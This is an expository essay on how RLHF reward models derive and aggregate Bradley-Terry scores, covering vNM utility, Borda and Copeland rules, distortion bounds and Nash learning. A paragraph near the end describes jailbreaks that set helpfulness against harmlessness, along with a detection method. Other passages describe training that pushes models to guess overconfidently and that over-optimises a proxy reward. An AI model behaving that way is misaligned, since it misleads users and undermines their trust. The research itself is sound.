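The two models give nearly the same relative sizes for moderate preferences, but a 99.9% preference is 6.9 times as large as a 73% preference under logit and 5.0 times as large under probit. Ann's choices would hardly help us decide between the models because, given her other two rates, logit implies that she picks C over A 95% of the time and probit implies 96%. Even if we knew the other rates exactly, she would have to compare C with A a few thousand times before we could reliably tell which model was right.

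There is also evidence against the assumption, shared by logit and probit, that choice rates depend only on the size of the gap in utility. People rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in some respect and better in none, which Ryan describes as a major limitation of such models. Suppose two responses are identical except that one misspells a name. Raters might pick the correct version 99.9% of the time even though they think the mistake is trivial. They might pick a brilliant essay over a competent one only 73% of the time, because essays are hard to compare. The Bradley-Terry score gap would then be seven times as large for the first pair as for the second. Because η differs between the pairs, even the ratio of the score gaps no longer reflects utility.

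So if Ann's choices fit the model, the scale is a cardinal measure of how reliably she chooses one option over another. A gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, whatever explains those odds. For the scale to also be a cardinal measure of how strongly she prefers one option, the link function must be right and η must be the same for every pair. Her choices provide little evidence about either condition.

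### Scores from a trained reward model

Ann's scores came from many repetitions of the same comparisons. Some uses of the Bradley-Terry model for AI come close to this. In a chatbot arena, people compare responses from different language models, and each language model gets one score. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

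Reward models have to score every response, but raters typically compare each response with just one other, once. A dataset with 100,000 responses might therefore contain only 50,000 comparisons. If we fitted a separate score to each response, the gap between the two scores in each pair would grow without limit, because one response won the pair's only comparison. No chain of comparisons would link one pair to another either. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a single choice shows only which response the rater prefers, so standard training must rely entirely on the model's generalisation between comparisons to learn how strong the preference is.

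A simple model proposed by Springall in 1973 shows how this generalisation works. It calculates each score as a weighted sum of measured features, so options with similar features get similar scores. Suppose the only feature is whether a response cites a source, and that when just one response in a pair did so, raters chose it 73% of the time. The fitted model would then give one extra point to any response that cites a source. The gap would be the same for every such pair, including pairs where raters would always have picked the response with the citation and pairs where they would have been evenly split. A neural network uses far more complicated features, but it too must infer choice rates from groups of pairs that it treats as similar. The gaps between its scores therefore depend on how it groups responses as well as on what the raters chose.

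The gaps between scores can also depend on how long training lasts. A network flexible enough to memorise each comparison could keep reducing its training error by widening them. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train reward models on only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

Sun and colleagues prove that, across most of the range of responses, a neural network's scores approach the true scores plus a constant as the number of comparisons grows, so the gaps between scores become accurate. The proof assumes that the true scores vary smoothly with the network's representation of the responses and that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can't show that the formula is right. The proof also implies that large gaps are harder to estimate. If the estimated choice rate for a pair falls from 73% to 72%, the gap shrinks by only 0.05, but if it falls from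 99.9% to 99.8%, the gap shrinks by 0.69. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses whose scores are fairly close.

Scores also can't be compared across prompts if raters only compare responses to the same prompt, as they usually do. We could add 3 to the score of every response to a question about tax without changing any of the probabilities in the data. If a cake recipe scores 4 and some tax advice scores 2, the recipe isn't necessarily the better response, because the comparisons don't fix a common zero for the network's scores. Asking raters to compare responses to different prompts would link the two groups. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons for another reason. They show that, under fairly general assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in utility on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes it easier for annotators to identify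 the better one. It is less clear what question annotators would be answering, since an excellent response to one prompt may help its reader less than a mediocre response to a more important prompt.

These problems matter less if developers only need to choose the best of several responses to one prompt. Any increasing transformation of the scores selects the same response, so the scores need only be ordinal. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency and argue that it makes the Bradley-Terry model unnecessary for this purpose. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected in its pair, without showing it the other response. The classifier's score estimates the log odds that a response wins against a randomly drawn opponent. If each of Ann's options met the other two equally often, these scores would rank A, B and C correctly,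 but the gaps would be 1.4 and 2.7 instead of 1 and 2. The gaps would also change if the mix of opponents changed.

Order consistency is enough when the result of each choice is certain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. That choice depends on how far apart the three outcomes are in value, as well as on their order.

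## What does training assume when it maximises expected Bradley-Terry score?

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability and draws one at random. Its policy, the full set of these probabilities, is therefore a lottery over responses. Training to maximise expected Bradley-Terry score ranks these lotteries by their average score. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's (vNM) theorem justifies this ranking when the scores come from a person's choices between gambles. Bradley-Terry scores instead come from how reliably people choose one response over another, with no gamble involved, so the training assumes that they are also vNM utilities.

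### The objective and its solution

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard objective. For one prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − (1/β) Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where *y* runs over the possible responses, *r*(*y*) is the score of a response, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the base model gives it. The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Developers choose β, and a larger β means a lighter penalty. (It has nothing to do with the annotator's ability that Sun and colleagues call β.) The full objective averages this quantity over prompts. Lambert explains that training needs such a restraint because the reward model is at best a proxy for the real goal, which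 makes over-optimisation likely.

To solve the problem, multiply each π₀(*y*) by exp(β*r*(*y*)), and let Z be the total of these products. Dividing each product by Z gives a new policy,

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*))/Z.

The objective then equals (1/β) ln Z minus 1/β times the divergence of π from π\*. Z doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π\*, which makes the divergence zero.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce A, B and C, and Ann's scores for them are 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 4% of the time, B 11% and C 84%. Under Luce's rule, Ann would choose among the three at the same rates, so the trained model reproduces her inconsistency as well as her ranking. With β = 0.5 it gives C 63% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99.99%.

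As the penalty approaches zero, a network that could represent any policy would always give the top-scoring response, and a ranking of the responses would be enough to identify it. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter because the penalty keeps the policy spread over many responses, because one network has to handle every prompt, and because the same kind of response can turn out well or badly.

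### What cancels and what doesn't

Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies all the products and Z by the same number, so the policy doesn't change. The arbitrary zero point of the scores is therefore harmless here, even if it differs between prompts. A policy also can't raise its expected score by favouring prompts with high scores, because it doesn't determine which prompts users send.

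For one person, the unit of the scores doesn't matter either. If Ann's scores are η*v* plus a constant, the exponent in the solution is βη*v*, so doubling her consistency parameter η has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, which developers tune anyway. They can't learn η from her comparisons, but they don't need to as long as it is constant.

Differences in η between prompts do not cancel out in training. Suppose Ann asks about tax and baking equally often, and the base model is equally likely to give a good or a poor answer to each prompt. The good answer is better by 2 units of utility for tax and by 1 for baking. Tax answers are harder to judge, so η is 0.5 for tax and 2 for baking, and the score gaps are 1 and 2. With β = 1, the trained model gives the good answer 73% of the time for tax and 88% for baking. If η were 1 for both, the rates would be 88% for tax and 73% for baking.

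This solution treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that helps with one topic can hurt another. Suppose an update raises the chance of a good baking answer by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a good tax answer by the same amount. If we ignore the penalty, training favours this update because it raises the expected score by 0.05, even though it lowers Ann's expected utility by 0.05. Collecting more comparisons within each topic can't uncover the mistake, because they identify only the product of η and utility.

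### Ann's two scales side by side

Even with a single prompt and a constant η, a person's scores may rank lotteries differently than the person would. Suppose Ann asks a factual question. A is a wrong answer, B is an admission of uncertainty with some general pointers, and C is a correct and specific answer. The language model's specific answers are sometimes wrong, so developers can't simply train it to give C. They can train it either to give B or to give a specific answer, which is a gamble between A and C.

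| Scale | A | B | C | Even gamble on A or C | Higher value | Chance of C at which the gamble equals B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vNM utility | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | B | 80% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Gamble | 33% |
| Bradley-Terry strength, exp(*r*) | 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 10.5 | Gamble | 9% |

Ann wants a specific answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Training on the expected Bradley-Terry score favours a specific answer whenever that chance exceeds a third. Between a third and 80%, training therefore pushes the model to guess when Ann would rather it admitted uncertainty. The penalty doesn't correct this, because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the base model and not on which risks Ann accepts. If the base model usually guesses, the penalty adds to the pressure to guess.

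The scores measure how reliably Ann chooses, not her welfare. She may pick C over B so often only because a correct answer is easy to recognise. A company answering millions of prompts may have reason to be neutral towards risk even if Ann isn't, because good and bad luck will average out. But that would justify maximising expected score only if the scores measured welfare.

### When the two scales agree

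The scales agree if Ann's choices between gambles follow the same logistic rule as her other choices, with expected utility inside it. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, study this model. The decision-maker's impression of a gamble is its expected vNM utility plus a Gumbel error of size σ, so the probability of choosing gamble X over gamble Y is

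1/(1 + exp(−(EU(X) − EU(Y))/σ)),

where EU stands for expected utility. Since a certain outcome counts as a gamble, the formula also covers ordinary comparisons of responses. Their Bradley-Terry scores are then *u*/σ plus a constant. Dividing by σ and adding a constant are both admissible on an interval scale, so the expected score ranks every gamble as Ann does.

Ann's choices don't meet this condition. If her utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, then σ must be 0.8 for her to pick B over A 73% of the time. She should then pick C over B only 56% of the time, but she does so 88% of the time. We could also test the condition by repeatedly asking her to choose between B and the even gamble. If her scores were vNM utilities, she would take the gamble 62% of the time. Ordinary reward data can't provide this test because raters never see the gamble.

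Chen and Liu set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, then estimate *u* and σ together from choices between gambles. Their test on a simulated investor shows that the method can recover utilities when the model is true, but it doesn't show that people fit the model.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, call the model "problematic". It adds a separate error to each gamble's expected score, so the values a person acts on at any moment almost never have the expected-utility form. The model can also make someone choose a plainly worse gamble. Suppose Ann scores A at 0 and C at 3, and can have either a 50% chance of C or a 49% chance of C, with A otherwise. Her expected scores are 1.5 and 1.47, so the logistic rule has her choosing the worse gamble about 49% of the time.

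Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer axiomatised an alternative in 2006 in which the randomness is in the utilities of the outcomes. On each occasion Ann has one utility function and maximises its expected value, so she takes the 50% chance whenever she currently likes C more than A, which is 95% of the time. Both models can produce the same choice rates for A, B and C themselves, so we can't infer from those rates alone how Ann would choose between gambles.

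### Noise in choices between gambles

*Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) reports that experiments since 1951 have found substantial switching in repeated choices between gambles, in some cases when the choices were only minutes apart and nothing relevant had changed. Chen and Liu cite an average consistency of about 75–85%.

Wilcox identifies a problem with putting expected utility inside a logistic choice rule with constant noise. If two gambles have the same average payoff but one is riskier, a more risk-averse person should choose the safer one more often. But a very risk-averse person's utility curve may be almost flat across a range of large sums. The gap in expected utility is then tiny compared with the noise, so the model predicts that she chooses almost at random.

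His solution is to divide the gap by the range of utilities at stake, so that the chance of choosing gamble S over gamble T becomes

1/(1 + exp(−λ(EU(S) − EU(T))/(*u*(best) − *u*(worst)))),

where "best" and "worst" are the best and worst outcomes in the pair, and λ measures precision. He took the idea from research on perception. In experiments from the 1950s, listeners confused particular tones more often when the full set of tones covered a wider range.

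Wilcox tested the proposal on choices that John Hey and Chris Orme had collected from 80 people, with outcomes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. He fitted several models to gambles that included £0 as an outcome and used them to predict choices among gambles on £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test, because the average share of safe choices fell from 76% in the gambles used for fitting to 38% in the gambles he predicted. Scaling noise by the range gave significantly better predictions than all three rival accounts. With the worst rival excluded, changing the account of noise improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by up to 113 points, while replacing expected utility with a more flexible theory improved it by at most 21. On the data used for fitting, the advantage over two of the rivals wasn't convincingly significant. These results also come from a single experiment about money.

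If raters' noise also grows with the range of utility among the responses, η will be lowest on the prompts where the choice of response matters most. Suppose responses to a request for a birthday greeting range over 1 unit of utility and responses to a question about chest pain range over 10. Noise proportional to the range would give both sets the same spread of scores, so training would give the two prompts equal weight. This extends Wilcox's rule beyond his evidence. He applies it to pairs of gambles in which neither is plainly better, and raters judging text may behave differently.

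Noise also complicates the evidence against expected utility. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, most people switched from 3,000 to 4,000 when both chances of winning were cut to a quarter, a pattern economists call the "common ratio effect". McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that noise alone can produce a milder version of it. Cutting both chances to a quarter does the same to the gap in expected utility, so choices move closer to 50–50. If everyone had the same utilities and the same logistic noise, the share choosing 3,000 would fall from 80% to 59%. Such noise could not explain why the share fell below half in the experiment.

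Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore count a violation only when the majority choice reverses. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% show the common ratio effect by this standard and 7% show its opposite. An earlier survey that used a weaker standard put the share consistent with the effect at 78%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, which cover a wider range of gambles, the effect and its opposite each appear in 10% of cases. Noise seems to explain some but not all of the older evidence, and how often people violate the theory depends heavily on the gambles they face.

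Some inconsistency in people's choices may be deliberate rather than error. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) develops models in which people choose randomly on purpose, and this randomness has the same source as known violations of expected utility, such as a bias towards certainty. A logistic rule based on expected utility would misdescribe both the noise in these people's choices and their preferences.

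### Tests on language models' own choices

Researchers have also tested whether utilities fitted to language models' own comparisons extend to lotteries. These studies test the model's choices, so they don't show whether scores fitted to human raters are vNM utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that rationality tests of this general kind can help diagnose a trained system but aren't evidence that it has a stable utility function in the sense used in welfare economics.

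Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot. They fitted utilities to the choice rates with a version of Thurstone's model that allows each outcome its own amount of noise. They also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery directly. If the expected utility property holds, a lottery's utility should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The average gap between the two was smaller for more capable models. This was also true when the models had to judge the probabilities of events themselves, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. In that case, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

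This suggests that numbers fitted to choice rates can come to behave more like vNM utilities. But the test compares fitted numbers with each other and doesn't measure how often expected utility predicts a choice between two lotteries. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applies the logistic rule to expected utilities and fits it directly to models' choices between lotteries. It advises checking that the fitted utilities predict those choices well before using them to interpret a model's attitude to risk.

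Other results are less favourable. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's account, captured the risk preferences of Google's small model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four vNM axioms. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), it found widespread violations, but models that did more step-by-step reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms substantially better.

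A good fit to comparisons of certain outcomes doesn't show how a model chooses between gambles. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' comparisons predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, but none of those choices involved a lottery. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports choices between gambles and sure amounts. In one condition, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when its average payoff exceeded the sure amount and 0.2% of the time when it was lower. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. When the two averages were equal, the other six models took the gamble between 14% and 38% of the time. This is consistent with risk aversion, which comparisons of certain outcomes would not have revealed.

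## What is being aggregated when many people's comparisons train one model?

The scores in the last two sections came from Ann alone, but a pooled model learns from many people's comparisons without any record of who made them. If everyone had the same utilities and differed only through random error, pooling would just provide more data. But if their utilities differ, fitting the scores also determines whose preferences prevail, which makes it a form of voting, even if nobody chose the voting rule.

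### The voting rule inside a pooled model

Under ideal conditions we can say exactly which rule it is. Take a single prompt, and suppose we know P(*y* over *z*), the share of comparisons that response *y* wins against response *z* in the whole population. Suppose too that each response can have any score, whatever the others have. Developers form pairs by drawing two responses independently, with a chance *D*(*y*) of drawing *y*. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model then means choosing the scores *r* that minimise

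−Σ *D*(*y*)*D*(*z*) P(*y* over *z*) ln σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where σ is the logistic function and the sum covers every *y* and *z*. The Borda score of *y*, named after the eighteenth-century French voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers *y* to a randomly drawn response:

Borda(*y*) = Σ *D*(*z*) P(*y* over *z*).

Here the sum covers every *z*, and a response drawn against itself counts as winning half the time.

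The fitted scores rank the responses exactly as their Borda scores do, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If we raise *r*(*y*) slightly, the loss changes at the rate

*D*(*y*) Σ *D*(*z*)[σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − P(*y* over *z*)].

At the minimum this rate is zero, so Borda(*y*) = Σ *D*(*z*)σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)). Define *f*(*t*) = Σ *D*(*z*)σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)), which increases with *t*. The Borda score of every response is *f* of its fitted score, so a higher fitted score always goes with a higher Borda score. The proof assumes that the minimum occurs at finite scores, but not that anyone chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the central equation in 1929 while working on tournament results.

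Suppose 60% of people rank response X above Y and Y above Z, while 40% rank Y above Z and Z above X. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking, and developers draw the three responses equally often.

| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda score | Fitted score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 57% | 1.24 | 2 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 63% | 1.55 | 1 |
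| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The pooled model scores Y highest, although most people rank X first. Everybody ranks Y first or second, whereas 40% rank X last. No scores can match all three win rates, and the best-fitting scores imply that Y beats X 58% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%. Halpern and colleagues describe this result as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. The classic complaint about Borda's rule is that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

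The result also depends on which responses developers draw. If Z made up less than a fifth of the draws, Y would have fewer easy wins and X would rank first, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. This is a practical problem for language models because they often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores of others. They proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, which solves the problem relative to a chosen measure of similarity between responses.

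Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If X's supporters pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y would win only 40% of its comparisons with Z, and X would get the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the Borda result for language-model training in *Distributional Preference Learning* and pointed out this incentive to misreport.

### What changes if the majority decides each comparison

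Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every win rate then becomes 0 or 1, and if developers draw the responses equally often, a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beats. Ranking responses by that number is the Copeland rule. In the example, X now comes first. The gaps between the fitted scores would grow without limit, as they did when Ann always picked B over A, so developers need to penalize large scores to keep the gaps finite.

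Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend training on the majority label for each pair because this gives the highest score to any response that beats every other by majority vote. They add that ordinary training often does this already, since datasets commonly contain one person's label for each pair, and a single label is its own majority. But the guarantee is weaker with one label per pair, because if 60% of the population prefers X to Y, a randomly chosen rater still picks Y 40% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar pairs will therefore receive both kinds of label, and its scores will reflect the population's win rates.

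The Copeland rule also discards information, since a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Neither rule accounts for how much the outcome matters to each person.

### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company training a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families in the United States. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms students who can't otherwise see how they could afford college.

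Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y with a score difference of 2, and 40 people prefer Y to X with a difference of 4. Assume for now that everyone has the same consistency parameter η and that their differences share a unit. Each of the 60 picks X 88.1% of the time, and each of the 40 picks X 1.8% of the time. Overall, X wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6% of comparisons, so a pooled model gives X a lead of ln(0.536/0.464) = 0.14. But the mean of the individual differences is (60 × 2 − 40 × 4)/100 = −0.4, which favours Y.

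The logistic curve causes this reversal by compressing strong preferences. Doubling a difference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the preferred response from 88.1% to only 98.2%. Even if each of the 40 preferred Y by 400, X would win 52.8% of comparisons and lead by 0.11.

More data of the same kind wouldn't show which response is better on average. In a population where all 100 people prefer X by 0.14, X also wins 53.6% of comparisons. If each person answers once and anonymously, we can't tell this population from the divided one, even though X is better on average in this population and Y is better in the divided one. Halpern and colleagues state the general result: unless the link function is a straight line, win rates don't identify which response has the higher total welfare. With a straight line, the average of people's choice probabilities would depend only on their average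 difference in utility. A curve makes it also depend on how the differences are spread across people, so we can't recover the average difference from win rates even if we know the right curve.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

If we can't be sure of finding the best response, we can still ask how much worse the chosen one might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same η. They define the distortion of a rule as the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means the rule might achieve only half the highest average utility available.

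Their results depend on the quantity

*k* = (η/2)(1 + *e*^−η)/(1 − *e*^−η),

which is close to 1 when η is small and close to η/2 when it is large. If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below *k* for large sets of responses. For pooled Bradley-Terry learning, with no penalty for moving away from the base model, the distortion is at most *k*², and for large η it is at least about η. So the worst case grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η².

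| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee for any rule (*k*) | Upper bound for pooled learning (*k*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because consistent choices give less information about strength of preference. The factor *k* measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. It is the curve's slope at zero, where preferences are slight, divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference in utility.

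A population like the one Gölz and colleagues use in their proof shows why *k* is unavoidable. Let η be 4.6. A minority of 2.3% gets utility 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time, so the special response wins exactly 50% of its comparisons overall. Every other response also wins 50%. Nothing in the data shows which response is special, so a rule can do no better than pick at random. The special response's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 average of each other response.

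This argument depends on each person answering only once. If each person answered several times, a rule could look for people who keep choosing the same response. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to pooled learning and to any other rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every majority contest.

Pooled learning can perform far worse when training keeps the policy close to the base model. Suppose η is 10 and there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. One person in 5,000 values only *b*, at 1, and everyone else values *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0 and *c* at 1. If nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, the scores of *a* and *b* depend on how often each beats *c*. Both rarely do, but the minority's votes are enough to put *b* ahead. If the base model almost never produces *c*, the trained policy is left with *a* and *b*, and it favours *b*, even though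 *b*'s average utility is about 500 times lower. In general, this loss can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues also show that it can be unlimited if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

These are worst cases, and the example depends on people comparing responses that differ greatly from the base model's usual output. People often compare responses from the base model itself, and how badly pooled learning can do in that case is still an open question.

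### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It estimates how often people prefer one response to another, rather than scoring each response, and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the rate at which people prefer its response to its opponent's. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a single prompt and no penalty, this is an old voting rule called maximal lotteries.

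The difference is clearest when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues give the standard example, in which a third of people rank X above Y above Z, a third rank Y above Z above X, and a third rank Z above X above Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A pooled Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, which wrongly implies that people are evenly split on every comparison. Nash learning produces each response a third of the time, because any other mixture would lose to some alternative.

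The proof that its distortion is at most *k* is short. For any two utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve implies

σ(η(*u* − *v*)) − ½ ≤ (η/4)*u* − (σ(η) − ½)*v*.

Let *u* be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and *v* her utility from the best available policy's response, and average over people and responses. The average of the left side can't be negative, since no policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most *k* = (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½) times the Nash policy's. Pooled learning ensures only that the chosen response does well against an average opponent. Comparing it with the best response requires using that average opponent as an intermediate step, so the proof for pooled learning incurs the factor *k* twice.

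Nash learning keeps this guarantee when training limits how far the policy may move from the base model, but it doesn't solve the 60/40 problem. X wins 53.6% of comparisons, so the equilibrium is always to produce X. Setting η at 4 makes X worth 0.5 to each of the 60 and Y worth 1 to each of the 40, so the average utility is 0.3 for X and 0.4 for Y. The distortion is 1.33, well within the limit of 2.07.

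A good average does not protect particular groups either. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt the method to systems that know something about their users and can respond to them differently. Their algorithm achieves the same factor *k* for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into a single simulated choice for training and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended conversation, and the experiment assumes that a rating point is worth the same for everyone.

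The theoretical bounds rest on a similar assumption. A person's Bradley-Terry score differences are η times her differences in utility, so giving everyone the same η gives everyone the same unit. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 also fixes a common zero, which affects distortion because distortion is a ratio of averages. Suppose we add 0.99 to the utilities of the 97.7% majority in the population with the special response, so that they get 0.99 from the special response and 1 from the others. All utilities still lie between 0 and 1, and the choice probabilities don't change. This change is admissible on a difference scale, yet the ratio falls from 2.34 to 1.01. So we can use the bounds to judge how much welfare pooling can lose only if we already have an interpersonal scale, which the comparisons don't provide.

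### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Any voting rule should at least satisfy unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers response Y to response Z, Y should rank higher. The ideal pooled model satisfies this because anyone who prefers Y to Z also prefers Y to everything she ranks below Z, so Y must have the higher Borda score.

Real reward models can't set each response's score independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a network. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate unanimity.

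An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens. Suppose that every rater judges responses by detail and accuracy, with a weight of 0.5 on detail and 1 on accuracy. Response D is one unit more detailed than E and equally accurate. Response F is 0.1 units less detailed than E and 0.1 units more accurate. The raters therefore value D at 0.5, F at 0.05 and E at 0, and they all prefer F to E. Suppose also that the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, so the weights can't be arbitrarily large. D wins two of the three comparisons and differs from the other responses mainly in detail, so the best fit puts a weight of about 0.998 on detail and only 0.055 on accuracy. D then scores about 1, E scores 0 and F scores −0.09, so the model ranks E above F even though every rater prefers F.

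The example imposes a limit on the weights, but disagreement between raters has much the same effect. When some people choose D over E and others choose E over D, a large gap in either direction predicts many of their choices badly. This limits how far the model can separate the responses, and its predictions improve most when it separates them along features that vary a lot or appear in many comparisons. Those features may outweigh a small difference that everyone agrees on.

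Taking majority labels first doesn't fix this. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of features, every rule that uses only majority preferences can violate unanimity. They designed a more complicated rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies it. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of training but consider more flexible models. They find that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a limit on the size of its parameters. Unanimity does hold for weighted sums in an idealised case where the feature differences between compared options are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions, which suggests that choosing the comparisons carefully might help.

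Unanimity among thousands of raters is rare, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" could also be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher score. Their proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. More flexible models require larger examples. The construction uses 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

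### Attempts to represent the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an early way to detect disagreement among raters. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions she received. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that people judge the response differently.

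They tested it on data from the AI company Anthropic, which had asked for the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The method detected the conflict between the two aims without information about which instruction applied to each comparison. Many jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. When the researchers penalised responses with a wide range of scores, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses much less often. But the method learns from the same anonymous comparisons as a pooled model, so it can't distinguish populations that produce the same win rates.

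Later methods represent the disagreement more directly. Some divide raters into clusters and train a reward model for each. Halpern and co-authors (2025) instead train a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's win rates, without sorting the raters first. This preserves the disagreement, but not necessarily how strongly people hold their preferences. In the 60/40 case, one could match the win rate with a model that always picks X, used 53.6% of the time, and one that always picks Y, used the rest of the time. That mixture has the wrong group sizes and no information about the strength of anyone's preference.

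Personalised methods estimate a separate set of scores for each user, based on a handful of the user's choices and what the user has in common with others. Unlike pooled models, they keep each person's answers together, so with enough answers they could learn that 60 people prefer X by 2 points and 40 prefer Y by 4. The scores still wouldn't show whether those 40 people care more about the outcome or just choose more consistently.

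## How can one person's scores be put on the same scale as another's?

With enough answers from Ann and Ben, a developer could fit scores for each of them, but would still have to decide how a point on her scale compares with a point on his. Suppose X gives Ann 1 unit of utility more than Y, Y gives Ben 2 units more than X, and their units are the same size. Ann chooses carefully, with a consistency parameter η of 2, while Ben is often distracted and has an η of 0.5. Ann picks X 88% of the time, so her fitted scores differ by 2. Ben picks Y 73% of the time, so his differ by 1. A developer who added their scores would choose X, even though Y has the higher total utility.

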